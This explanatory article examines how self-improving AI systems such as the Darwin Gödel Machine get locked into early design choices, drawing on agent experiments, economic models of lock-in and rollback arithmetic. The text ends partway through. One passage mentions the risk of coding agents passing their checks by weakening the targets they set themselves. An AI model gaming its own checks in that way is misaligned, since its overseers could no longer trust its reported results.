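# Path dependence and irreversible self-modification in self-improving AI systems: why tests on present tasks miss future costs

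## How self-improving AI systems change themselves and decide what to keep

A self-improving AI system makes changes to itself that carry over to its later runs. These changes, called self-modifications, can be to its code, tools, memory, training process or the weights of its central model (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers have built several small systems that do this, most of them agents that write software. The largest AI companies now also use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones, with people in charge.

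Any self-improving AI system needs an acceptance test, which is a rule or benchmark for deciding whether to keep a proposed change. In practice, the test usually consists of tasks the system faces now. But a change can raise the score on present tasks and still make later improvements harder or impossible. This is the change's future cost, and tests on present tasks capture little or none of it. The size of future costs is an open question. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, so applying it to larger systems requires inference.

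The idea of machines that improve machines goes back at least to I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s about an "intelligence explosion" that might follow once machines could design more capable successors. By the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could rewrite the rules of thumb it used to solve problems. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the outputs and pruned unproductive rules by hand. The program could generate changes on its own but could not reliably identify the ones worth keeping.

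### The loop

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In rough outline, one turn of the loop begins when the system works on some tasks and records what happened. The improver, often the same model that did the tasks, reads the record and proposes a change, such as a better file-search tool. It applies the change to a copy of the system, which then takes the acceptance test. The next change can start from this copy if it passes; otherwise the system discards it. A version made by modifying an earlier one, directly or through several steps, is a descendant of that earlier version.

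A change counts as self-modification only if it carries over into later runs. An agent that corrects a faulty draft has improved the draft, but it starts its next run unchanged. Ren and colleagues make this precise by writing an agent at time $t$ as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the model's weights and $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold. The scaffold, which some writers call a harness, is the code around the model that turns it into an agent: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Working notes for a single task are not part of the pair, because the agent normally discards them when the task ends.

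A self-improving system can change its model's weights or the scaffold around the model. STaR, a method that Liu and colleagues describe, changes the weights. A model writes out chains of reasoning, a filter removes the bad ones, and further training on the rest produces a new model. An agent that gives itself a new file-search tool changes its scaffold but not its model. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and more reversible than weight changes. Changing the weights also usually requires a lot of computing and alters the model's behaviour broadly.

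How much else depends on the changed part also matters. Suppose a coding agent keeps notes on past tasks in a plain text file. Rewording the prompt it uses for writing unit tests is an ordinary change, because nothing else reads the prompt and the agent can restore the old wording later. Moving its notes into a database with fixed fields is an infrastructure change, a self-modification to something that later changes are built on. Every tool the agent writes from then on will read and write those fields. Interfaces, test suites and training pipelines are infrastructure in the same sense.

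The database also serves to introduce four terms.

- **Path dependence** is the situation in which the options open now, or their costs, depend on the order of earlier choices. An agent that chose its database before writing forty tools faces a different bill for changing the format than an agent that has written no tools yet.
- **Lock-in** is strong path dependence, in which leaving the current design costs more than any single step away from it returns. A test that judges one step at a time will then reject every step, even if the whole move would pay for itself.
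- **An irreversible change** is one whose earlier state nobody can restore at an acceptable cost. This is a matter of degree. If the agent kept a copy of the old text file, getting the notes back takes one command (restoring a stored earlier version is a rollback), whereas if it deleted the file and the database had no field for half of what was in it, that half is gone.
- **Technical debt**, a term from software engineering, is future work created by a change that meets an immediate need in a way that is harder to build on. The agent runs up some if it copies the database's field names into all forty tools instead of defining them once.

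### Proof as the acceptance test

An ideal acceptance test would count future costs in full. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that has one, at least on paper. The design in Schmidhuber (2003), *Gödel Machines*, starts with a program that does two jobs. One part acts in the world and collects rewards. The other part searches for proofs. It knows, as axioms, how the hardware works, how the environment may respond, what the machine's own initial code is, and what the machine is supposed to maximise. A typical choice for that last item is

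$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \,\Big|\, s, Env\right]$$

where $s$ is the machine's internal state, $Env$ the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ the end of the machine's life. $E_\mu$ is the expected value, given what the machine knows about how the environment behaves. The sum runs from the present moment $t$ to the end, and it has no discount: a reward lost a million steps from now counts as much as one lost at the next step.

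The proof searcher works through pairs of candidate rewrites and candidate proofs. It executes a rewrite only after proving that rewriting now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The rewrite may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's rule compares making a rewrite now with leaving the code as it is. An unmodified machine goes on searching, so the value of leaving the code alone already includes every better rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose rewrite A would add 10 units of reward over the machine's life but rule out rewrite B, which is worth 50 and which the machine would find tomorrow if it waited. A is an improvement on present results, but the rule compares 10 with roughly 50. To adopt A, the machine would have to prove that doing so is better than waiting. That is false, so a sound proof system cannot prove it, and the machine leaves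 its code alone. If A left B available, the comparison would be 60 against 50 and the machine could go ahead. For this reason, Schmidhuber can say that the strategy is not greedy, and his theorem calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal, relative to the machine's resources and its initial way of searching for proofs.

A Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove to be one. This limit is partly theoretical. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves any rewrite useful. There is also a practical limit, because modern agents run on large language models, and nobody has axioms from which to derive how such a model will behave after a change to its tools. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues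 (2025) give the example of a testing tool that is tuned for one setup and may confuse a coding agent in another. They concluded that proof was impractical and replaced it with measurement.

### Benchmark scores in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own source code. Its language model stays fixed, so only the scaffold changes. The first version was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. From there, the system repeats four steps.

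1. It picks a parent from an archive, which at the start holds only the first agent. The chance of being picked rises with an agent's benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, so that strong agents with few descendants get more turns. No agent's chance ever drops to zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes one feature to add.
3. It then receives that proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
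4. The child takes the benchmark, starting with ten tasks to check that it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts fifty more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.

A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase. Its score affects how likely it is to become a parent, so a working child with a poor score stays in the archive but is seldom chosen. The agents cannot edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, whereas Schmidhuber's machine has no part that is protected from its own edits.

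Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent gets a repository of Python code from an open-source project and has to change it to complete a given task, often by editing several files. They used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked to make sure every task is solvable. Polyglot covers several languages, including C++, Rust and Python, and mostly requires the agent to write a solution from scratch in one file. The score on both is the share of tasks solved. Each task is separate, so neither score depends on how easily anyone could build on the agent's solution afterwards.

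Over 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. These results are from 2025, and a 2024 model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) made the edits. Both models and scores have improved a lot since then. The changes were ones a competent engineer might have tried. The agent became able to view a file by line range and to replace a single string instead of overwriting the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

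The edit tool is a small component, but the agent uses it to make its later self-modifications. Changing it seems to have helped in this case. The final scaffold, which evolved around one model, also improved the results of other models, though by very different amounts. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into it, the model solved 59.5% of a 200-task sample, against 19% in the original scaffold. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 33% and 23%.

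Robeyns and colleagues published a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), at about the same time, in 2025. In SICA, a single agent also solves coding problems and modifies its own codebase. Zhang and colleagues see the search method as the main difference. They class SICA as hill climbing, a method that moves from one version to a better-scoring one. Their own system keeps weaker versions in an archive as possible starting points, and the archive also serves as a safeguard.

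Both designs depend on higher-scoring agents also being better at improving themselves. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues' stated key assumption is that coding benchmarks measure this ability, because self-modification is itself a coding task. This is plausible, but scores have turned out to be only weakly linked to later improvement. Even where the assumption holds, it covers only the agent's skill and not the condition of the code it passes on.

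### How much AI research AI does in late 2026

At the companies that build the strongest models, a model writes code for training and testing its successor, and staff direct and review the work. The next round of development builds on whatever the staff accept. The companies have begun to publish figures on how much of this work their models do.

Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). The 45-fold productivity increase in that headline refers to the volume of code per engineer. Writing code is only part of research, and Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, as Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported. Its estimate for February was under 1%. The 26% figure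 is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it is best read as rough.

To study how this affects the pace of progress, staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that judgment substantially uncertain. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration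 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise cannot be attributed to better ability alone. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

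Much of this work is on infrastructure. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) states that research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agent use among the company's researchers in January and has grown since. OpenAI staff also describe agents as excellent at troubleshooting its internal research systems. Several teams that ran office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one has dropped the sessions to work on other improvements.

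People still make the larger decisions. At OpenAI, they choose what to work on, which findings to follow up, and whether to scale up, halt or release a system. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the six months before the September report. The Decoder reported, in its account of Anthropic's scenarios for automated research, that human code review has become the new bottleneck at the company. A reviewer can reject a change that passes every test because it will be hard to build on, but review takes time, and the amount of code waiting for it has grown much faster than the number of reviewers.

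## How one change narrows the changes that can follow

When a self-improving system accepts a change, its next proposals will be edits to the altered system. An edit that was easy before may now be difficult, or the system may never propose it. This can happen in four ways: later parts can depend on the change, agents can copy its patterns into new code, tests and stored data can come to match it, and the change can alter the component that proposes the next change.

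Researchers have measured the copying directly and have some evidence on changes to the proposer. Support for the other two routes comes mostly from ordinary engineering experience and older examples outside AI.

### Parts, tests and data that fit the current design

The coding agent's forty tools all use its database. If the agent changes only the database format, the tools break, and if it converts only one tool to a new format, that tool can no longer find its data. The acceptance test would reject either edit.

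The history of railways suggests that the problem may persist even as the agent replaces its old tools. Puffert recounts in *Path Dependence* how the engineer George Stephenson set his rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had used that gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, yet more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's. None of the original equipment is still running, but track and wheels wear out at different times, and whatever replaces one has to fit the other. In the same way, the agent could rewrite all forty tools over a year, one at a time, and still have the database format it began with.

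Tests can fit the current design too. For example, a web service could equally well return a task's ID as a number or as a string of characters. An agent that writes the service with numbers will probably write a test that expects a number, and a later version that returns strings will fail it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, studied choices like this one and deliberately wrote tests that accept both versions. An agent checking one working version doesn't need to do this. If its tests become part of the acceptance test, they will favour the current design regardless of its merits. Stored data could have a similar effect, because a model trained on records of the old database calls would tend to keep making calls in the old form.

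Rules against cheating can also narrow later changes. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) told their agents that they could add harder targets but never weaken one they had set. This is a sensible guard against agents passing by making their targets easier, but it would also protect a test that had come to fit an outdated design. That probably mattered little in their study, where the scorers mostly measured results, such as points in a game, rather than the form of the code.

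### Copying the patterns already in the code

Zhu and colleagues (October 2026) tested what coding agents do when existing code, their own habits and new instructions conflict. They ran 5,625 trials with four agents: two Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code and two GPT models in OpenAI's Codex.

Most of the trials used a small task-management application with six endpoints, each an address where a web service answers one kind of request. Three dealt with tasks and three with projects, each in its own file. The agent had to add another task endpoint. Six design choices each had two acceptable versions, such as numbers or strings for IDs, and a lookup table or a chain of if-statements for labels. Every condition ran 15 times, each time on a fresh copy of the application.

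With all endpoints removed, the four agents shared the same default for each choice and picked it in 359 of 360 runs. When all six endpoints used the opposite version, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. For example, they used a lookup table for labels in 59 of 60 runs with no endpoints, but in none of 60 when every endpoint used a chain of if-statements.

The prompt in the second set of runs also asked agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, as many projects' guidelines do, so part of the effect comes from agents following an instruction. But the prompt did not name any convention, and the agents treated only some of the existing code as a guide. Zhu and colleagues put one version of each choice in some of the task endpoints and left the other version in the project endpoints. The agents adopted the first version in 21% of runs when one task endpoint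 had it, 49% when two did and 96% when all three did. When all three project endpoints had it and no task endpoint did, adoption was 4%. Which files contained the examples could matter as much as how many did. With one of the GPT models, moving two examples to a different pair of task files changed adoption from none of 15 runs to all 15.

A written rule broke the pattern. The researchers made every endpoint conflict with a target version, then stated in the task description that the target took precedence over existing code. Agents passed the tests and used the target in 59 of 60 runs, compared with none of 60 without guidance. With a code example but no rule, they did so in only 38 of 60. The rule worked just as well when placed in the instruction file that an agent loads at the start of each session.

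The results largely held in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. For error handling, all 945 working additions that could be classified as one version or the other matched the nearby code. For response format, 355 of 417 such additions matched. Claude Sonnet did not follow the local format in any of its 30 runs on one project where that format differed from its default. A rule in the instruction file raised the number of successful runs from 0 of 120 to 117.

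So existing patterns narrow what agents do by default far more than what they are able to do. One line of text can redirect them, but a person or the agent itself must first notice that the pattern is bad and write the line. Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether any pattern made the code harder to build on. They also did not have agents add one part after another, so we can only guess how a pattern would spread. Their results for mixed code hint that it might not always spread. Agents used a version found in one of three files for 21% of additions, and a version found in two of three for 49%, both less than the version's share of the files. A uniform pattern seems much more likely to last.

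### Changing what proposes the next change

A copied pattern affects the places where the agent copies it, but a change to the proposer can affect every later proposal. The Darwin Gödel Machine's new edit tool was such a change. In Hyperagents, a 2026 system, the agent can also edit the procedure that produces the next edit, as Liang and colleagues note.

A November 2026 study by Liang and colleagues tested how much a small difference in the proposer matters by varying only a short passage in a coding agent's instruction file. Four versions of the passage drew on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. One, labelled "openness", told the agent to prefer bold transformations to small adjustments. Its opposite, "conservation", told the agent to take the smallest well-verified step and reuse proven approaches. The study also included a control passage stating that the agent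 had no values, and a placebo of similar length about things like birdsong and afternoon light.

In each run, Claude Opus 5 improved a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. A session began with the code and notes the previous one had saved, and the agent had no other memory. There were 360 runs, ten for each combination of six passages and six tasks.

The passages changed what the agents built. One task, from a programming contest, was to draw a polygon on a map of the sea that encloses many mackerel and few sardines. All ten conservation runs ended with programs that built the polygon out of columns, which restricts its shape, while all ten openness runs ended with methods free of that restriction. The openness programs averaged 1,771 lines and 571,927 points, and the conservation programs averaged 395 lines and 511,544 points. With no values, the average was 550,220 points.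 Across all six tasks, openness scored above the no-values control overall and conservation scored below it, but the order varied by task, and openness came third on the game 2048.

It is less clear how much of this came from inheritance. The framework restored the passage before every session, so an openness agent received it 15 times. That repetition could have made its programs diverge from the others even if earlier choices had not constrained later ones. Switching the passage halfway through a run would help separate the two explanations, but the study did not test this.

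The code measurements are also ambiguous. Liang and colleagues measured how often a program's five nearest neighbours, judged by code size and structure, came from runs with the same passage. On the contest task, the share rose from 20% after the first session to 33% after the last, against about 15% expected by chance. After adjustment for program length, the share was 20% at both points, so much of the growing separation on that task was a difference in size. Liang and colleagues also ran many significance tests without correcting for their number, and the score gap between openness and conservation disappeared on the cheaper model Claude Haiku.

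In a side experiment that bears more directly on changes to the proposer, Liang and colleagues let the agents revise their own value statements on the contest task and carry the revisions forward. The range of the groups' average scores shrank to about a third, whereas it should have grown if initial dispositions tended to entrench themselves. Openness decreased, conservation increased, and most of the revised statements became specific to the task. This is evidence that a poor early disposition does not necessarily reinforce itself, although the experiment covered only one task and 15 sessions.

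Another comparison used 2048, a game in which a player slides and merges numbered tiles. In the main version, agents could rewrite the whole program. In a second version, the researchers supplied a fast search engine that the agents could tune but not replace. In the second version, average scores changed little from session to session, and the gap between the best and worst value statements fell from 1.81 to 0.70 standard deviations. Because the engine could not be replaced, later choices had less to affect. This does not show that fixing the engine was a mistake, since it may have been a good starting point.

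### Increasing returns

Economists, who have studied this problem for longer, use the term increasing returns when a technique becomes more valuable as more people use it. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) applies the idea to the typewriter keyboard. In David's account, schools first taught eight-finger touch typing on the QWERTY layout. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could find trained typists, which gave more people a reason to learn QWERTY.

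Puffert summarises three conditions for this kind of persistence from David's early work. The parts of the system must fit one another, a shared technique must become more valuable with wider use, and investments in it must be hard to reverse. The agent's database could meet all three. The agent's tools must match its format, each new tool makes the database more useful, and the work put into forty tools is largely lost if the format is replaced, though how much is lost depends on how much work conversion takes.

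Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, found that such a process can end in an inefficient outcome even when every choice is rational. His 1989 version of the model includes a simple example. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 with every ten. After 30 adoptions each, they would be worth the same, and beyond that B would be worth more. But if each newcomer looks only at current payoffs, nobody ever adopts B, because the first newcomer compares 10 with 4 and the thirty-first compares 13 with 4.

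An acceptance test can produce the same result within a single system. Suppose design X scores 60 on the test and gains 1 point with each part built on it. Design Y scores 58 and gains 2. After $n$ parts,

$$X(n) = 60 + n, \qquad Y(n) = 58 + 2n.$$

The test compares X as built, with all its parts, to a fresh Y that has none.

| Parts built on X | X as built | Fresh Y | Y, had the system chosen it at the start | Further parts before a switch draws level |
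|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 58 | 58 | 2 |
| 2 | 62 | 58 | 62 | 4 |
| 5 | 65 | 58 | 68 | 7 |
| 10 | 70 | 58 | 78 | 12 |

X wins the test every time, by a growing margin. After ten parts X scores 70, but Y would have scored 78 if it had been chosen at the start. If the system switches to Y at this point, Y will score $58 + 2m$ after $m$ further parts, while X would have scored $70 + m$, so Y needs 13 parts to move ahead. At the start it would have needed only three, and each part built on X adds one to that number.

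The example assumes that every part is lost in a switch. Suppose instead that the agent could carry some of the ten parts over to Y without extra work, and that each was worth 2 points there. With six of them, Y would start at 70, level with X. With seven, it would start at 72, and the ordinary test would approve the switch at once. Lock-in on this scale therefore depends on the parts being hard to convert, and an agent that can rewrite its own tools quickly may escape it.

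Y also shows that an infrastructure change can widen later options. It lowers the score by 2 points today but makes every later part worth more. A better edit tool or a cleaner interface may do the same, as may the instruction files in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, which made it easy to depart from old patterns. A test on present tasks misses these changes as well as the ones that narrow options. Because it measures only today's score, it will reject Y and keep X. Liang and colleagues included the line "possibility kept open beats possibility spent" in their openness statement to ask the agent to give some weight to later options, and openness had the best average rank across the tasks. But they also called for bold rewrites in the same statement, which may explain the result.

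### Whether harmful lock-in is rare

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis argued that past choices often shape present ones but seldom trap anyone in an avoidable mistake. They distinguished three degrees of path dependence. Let $V(a)$ be the discounted sum of future benefits minus costs from taking action $a$ now.

In first-degree path dependence, a choice $a_0$ has a lasting effect on what is possible later, but the effect is harmless because no available alternative had a higher $V$. In the second degree, some alternative $a_1$ did have $V(a_1) > V(a_0)$, but nobody knew it. People may regret the outcome, but they made no error given what they knew. In the third degree, people knew of a better, feasible alternative and took $a_0$ anyway, so this is the only degree that involves an avoidable mistake.

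Liebowitz and Margolis then asked when Arthur's example would be an avoidable mistake. If the adopters know the payoffs, expect more than thirty adoptions, and all benefit from later growth, they can choose B themselves. If early adopters never share in the later gains, someone must pay them to choose B first. An owner of B would have reason to do so, just as a landowner might offer cheap leases to the first firms in a new district and collect higher rents once others arrive. An avoidable mistake therefore requires adopters who know only their own next payoff, and someone who knows B would be better in the long run but passes up the profit from promoting it. Liebowitz and Margolis called these conditions very restrictive.

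Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the famous cases. VHS drove the Beta video format from the market, though many people believed Beta was better. They argued that the main difference was that VHS cassettes were larger and could record for longer, which buyers wanted. In earlier work on keyboards, they cited studies that put the Dvorak layout's advantage over QWERTY at 2 to 6% at most. Puffert considers the early history of QWERTY unsettled, because it depends on how much of the typing instruction came from the manufacturers, who could have promoted other layouts.

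David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that the three degrees classify outcomes by efficiency, whereas path dependence is a property of a process. He defined a random process as path dependent if the probabilities of its long-run outcomes depend on its history. The process is locked in when it has entered a region, good or bad, that it cannot leave without an outside shock. He also thought that Liebowitz and Margolis had made serious lock-in rare by definition, because rational people would already have switched if everyone knew that they would gain after paying all the costs of switching.

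David's more practical point is that a switch that would take too much work today may have been easy to avoid earlier. In the example above, keeping X after ten parts can be right if the system will add only five more, but that doesn't mean the 8 lost points were unavoidable when the system first chose X. David mentions the work of preparing old software for the year 2000, which people counted as productive investment although some of it was a deferred cost of earlier decisions.

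Others have questioned how far foresight and ownership help. Puffert argues that the interesting historical cases typically involve imperfect foresight, so a technique can win before anyone knows what its rivals would have been worth. *Disruption costs, learning by doing, and the choice of technology* (Pérez and Ponce, 2013) models competing firms. A firm that adopts a new technology starts at a disadvantage and needs customers to learn to use it, but a rival that expects to profit from the adopter's failure may capture those customers. Firms in the model sometimes fail to adopt technologies that would leave some people better off and nobody worse off, or prefer ones that pay sooner but are worth less overall.

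By Liebowitz and Margolis's reasoning, a company that runs one self-improving system should avoid most bad lock-in. Unlike a market, it owns the later versions, would collect their gains, and doesn't have to coordinate thousands of separate adopters. But a loop that keeps whatever scores best on present tasks behaves like the adopters in Arthur's example, who consider only the next payoff. That short-sightedness is a strong assumption to make about a market, but it is built into a test that scores only present tasks.

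Such a system could fall under any of the three degrees. If it will add no more than two parts before someone replaces it, X is a good choice and the path dependence is harmless. If nobody could have learned in time that Y gains faster, the result is unfortunate but not an error. Choosing X is an avoidable mistake if the designers could have learned this with reasonable effort but used an acceptance test that didn't measure it. Learning this is easier with software than it was with railways, because the designers can copy the system and build a few parts on each design.

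Even so, a short trial may not show which design is better. Suppose the scores are percentages of 200 tasks solved, the number used in the Darwin Gödel Machine's largest evaluation. A score near 60% then has a standard error of about 3.5 points. After three parts, X and Y would score 63 and 64, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. After ten parts the gap would be 8 points, still less than two standard errors of the difference if each design were tested on a separate sample of tasks. Testing both on the same tasks would help, as would a larger benchmark. The designers might still have to build ten parts with each design, and whether X was an avoidable mistake depends on whether the points saved would have been worth the effort of that trial.

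## How far a change can be undone

An obvious reply to worries about lock-in is that software is easy to restore. Programmers routinely store every version of their code, and an agent can do the same with its scaffold. If a self-modification turns out badly, the agent loads the previous version. On this view, the agent loses little more than the time it takes to notice the mistake.

Many changes to a self-improving AI system can be undone, but this depends on what the change affected and what has happened since. A reworded prompt can easily be changed back, even a year later.

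Going back from the database to the old text file also takes no work on the first day, but it takes more with every tool that comes to depend on the database. Other changes, such as sending an email, cannot be undone at all.

### What a stored copy does not restore

Suppose the agent moved its notes from a text file into the database in March and tries to undo the change in April. It can restore the March copy of its code with one command, but that code reads the text file, and the past month's notes are in the database. If the agent restores the March notes as well, it loses a month of records. To keep them, it has to write a converter, which can recover only the information the database had fields for.

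Other teams may have changed their own systems since the agent made its change. If the agent's service began returning task IDs as strings in March, other teams may have written programs by April that expect strings, and going back to numbers would break those programs. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes this as normal in old codebases, where the repository no longer fully records how the system behaves because some of the knowledge, and the expectations of other teams, exist only outside it. Restoring the repository doesn't change that knowledge or those expectations.

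Restoring a saved copy of the system doesn't undo what the system did while the change was in force. A faulty agent may have sent messages, spent money or published code. If it produced training data for the next model, that model keeps what it learned even after the agent has gone back to its old code.

Loading the copy saved in March removes the bad change, but also every good change made since. The alternative is to remove only the bad change and repair whatever depends on it, which can be a small job or a very large one.

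### Why early changes cost more to undo

A simple model gives a rough idea of how big that job is. Suppose each new change builds on exactly one earlier change, chosen at random. Undoing a change then affects everything built on it, directly or through several steps. Let $S_i(n)$ be the average number of changes affected, including change $i$ itself, when change $i$ is undone after the system has made $n$ changes.

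When change $i$ is new, nothing depends on it, so $S_i(i) = 1$. When the system has made $m$ changes, the next one joins the affected group if it builds on a member of that group. On average, the chance of this is $S_i(m)/m$, so

$$S_i(m+1) = S_i(m) + \frac{S_i(m)}{m} = S_i(m)\,\frac{m+1}{m}.$$

Multiplying these fractions from $m = i$ up to $m = n-1$ cancels everything except the first denominator and the last numerator, which leaves

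$$S_i(n) = \frac{n}{i}.$$

| Change to undo | After 10 changes | After 100 changes | After 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5th | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 50th | – | 2 | 20 |

Undoing change 5 of 100 affects about 20 changes, and undoing change 50 affects 2. A full rollback to the version before change 5 would discard 96 changes, including about 76 unrelated to change 5. Removing only change 5 keeps those 76, but someone has to identify them.

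Results vary widely around these averages. In this model, undoing change 5 of 100 affects 40 or more changes about one time in eight, while about one time in 25 nothing depends on it.

The model's results are also more favorable to self-improving systems than the first rows of the table suggest. Undoing one of the hundred changes affects about 5 changes on average, and this rises only to about 7.5 with a thousand changes. Most changes can be undone with little effect, and a few early ones account for most of the potential disruption. Delay matters most for those early changes. If the system makes ten more changes before anyone notices a mistake, undoing change 5 affects 3 changes on average, compared with 1.2 for change 50.

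In real systems, a change usually builds on more than one earlier change, so undoing a change affects more of the later ones. If each change built on two randomly chosen earlier changes instead of one, undoing change 50 of 100 would affect nearly 4 changes, and undoing change 5 would affect most of the hundred. Dependencies also cluster around infrastructure, so a late infrastructure change can be harder to undo than an early change to something minor.

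Good design can reduce the work of undoing a change. If all forty tools reach the database through one shared module, the agent can change the format by rewriting only that module. By then, the agent may also have deleted or replaced some of the dependent parts, and others may need only a check. The formula illustrates how the work can grow as a change ages, but nobody has fitted it to a real self-improving system.

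### Keeping an archive of earlier versions

Some designs make returning to an earlier version part of the self-improvement loop. Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm undoes changes that later rewards don't justify. The Darwin Gödel Machine can start its next change from any version in its archive, so it can abandon a bad series of changes without repairing it.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this helps by running the system with other rules for choosing which version to modify. In one run, it always modified its latest version that could still edit code. In another, meant to imitate SICA, it always modified its best-scoring version so far.

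| Parent of the next version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting agent) | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Any version in the archive, with strong and little-used ones favoured | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks, so they differ from the full-benchmark results.

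The system without an archive, which always built on its latest version, barely improved. Zhang and colleagues explain that a bad self-modification made later improvements harder, because the system had nothing else to build on. With the archive, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, but without it only 32.5% could. The rate was also 32.5% in a run where the unimproved starting agent made every modification. After 80 rounds of changing itself, the system without an archive seems to have been no more reliable at producing working agents than the starting agent.

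This comparison exaggerates the benefit of an archive, though. The latest-version rule accepted any change that left the agent able to edit code, even if its score fell, and few designers would run a loop that way. A rule that always returns to the best-scoring version is a more realistic comparison, since it can also recover from a bad change. The archive scored about 10 points higher than that rule on SWE-bench and about 8 points higher on Polyglot.

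Those gains are less certain. The Polyglot gap is four tasks out of 50, and even with 200 tasks per agent, the SWE-bench gap would be only about two standard errors. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

A plausible reason for the gain is that the archive kept versions that scored worse than their parents. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent passed through two such versions, at iterations 4 and 56. A system that always returned to its best scorer would have abandoned both. Besides serving as a backup, an archive lets a system keep a change that lowers its score now but may lead to better versions later.

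The Darwin Gödel Machine is close to the best case for rollback. Everything it changes is code, it runs in an isolated environment, and no users or outside programs depend on it. But returning to an old version still means giving up the good changes made on that branch since then, because the system has no step for merging branches.

### Logs that allow replay and forking

An archive stores finished versions of a system, while a log can also store the changes between them. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a framework built around a log that the agent can add to but never edit. Each entry records an event, such as a tool call, a model's answer or a change to the agent's own rules, and usually names the event that triggered it. The framework works out the agent's current state by replaying the log from the start.

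Language models can give different answers to the same request, so replaying a run would normally produce a different history. ActiveGraph avoids this by storing each answer under a code computed from the full request. When the same request comes up in a replay, the framework uses the stored answer instead of calling the model again.

This also makes it easy to fork a run, meaning to branch off from an earlier point in it. If someone changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps don't have to be computed again. A self-improving agent could test a self-modification this way by forking the run when the change is proposed, applying the change in one branch, running both branches forward and comparing them. Nakajima suggests this use but did not build or test a self-improving agent.

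Nakajima's further argument that self-modification is dangerous on conventional designs because it is invisible and irreversible seems too strong. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a complete record of its changes using ordinary stored versions. The log would add a more efficient way to compare two futures from the same starting point.

The saving is limited to the steps before the fork. To learn what would have happened without change 5, the agent must rerun the later steps wherever its requests differ, and these reruns make up most of the work in the $n/i$ model. The log could help identify which later changes depended on the bad one, although a record of what triggered a change may not list everything the change relies on.

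Nakajima names other limits. A tool that affects the outside world still does so the first time it runs, and replay reproduces only the record of that effect. Changing the event format is still a burden once the log contains old events, so the log itself can be hard to change. Replay also takes longer as the log grows, and the framework currently replays even a million-event run in full.

### AI has made rewriting cheap

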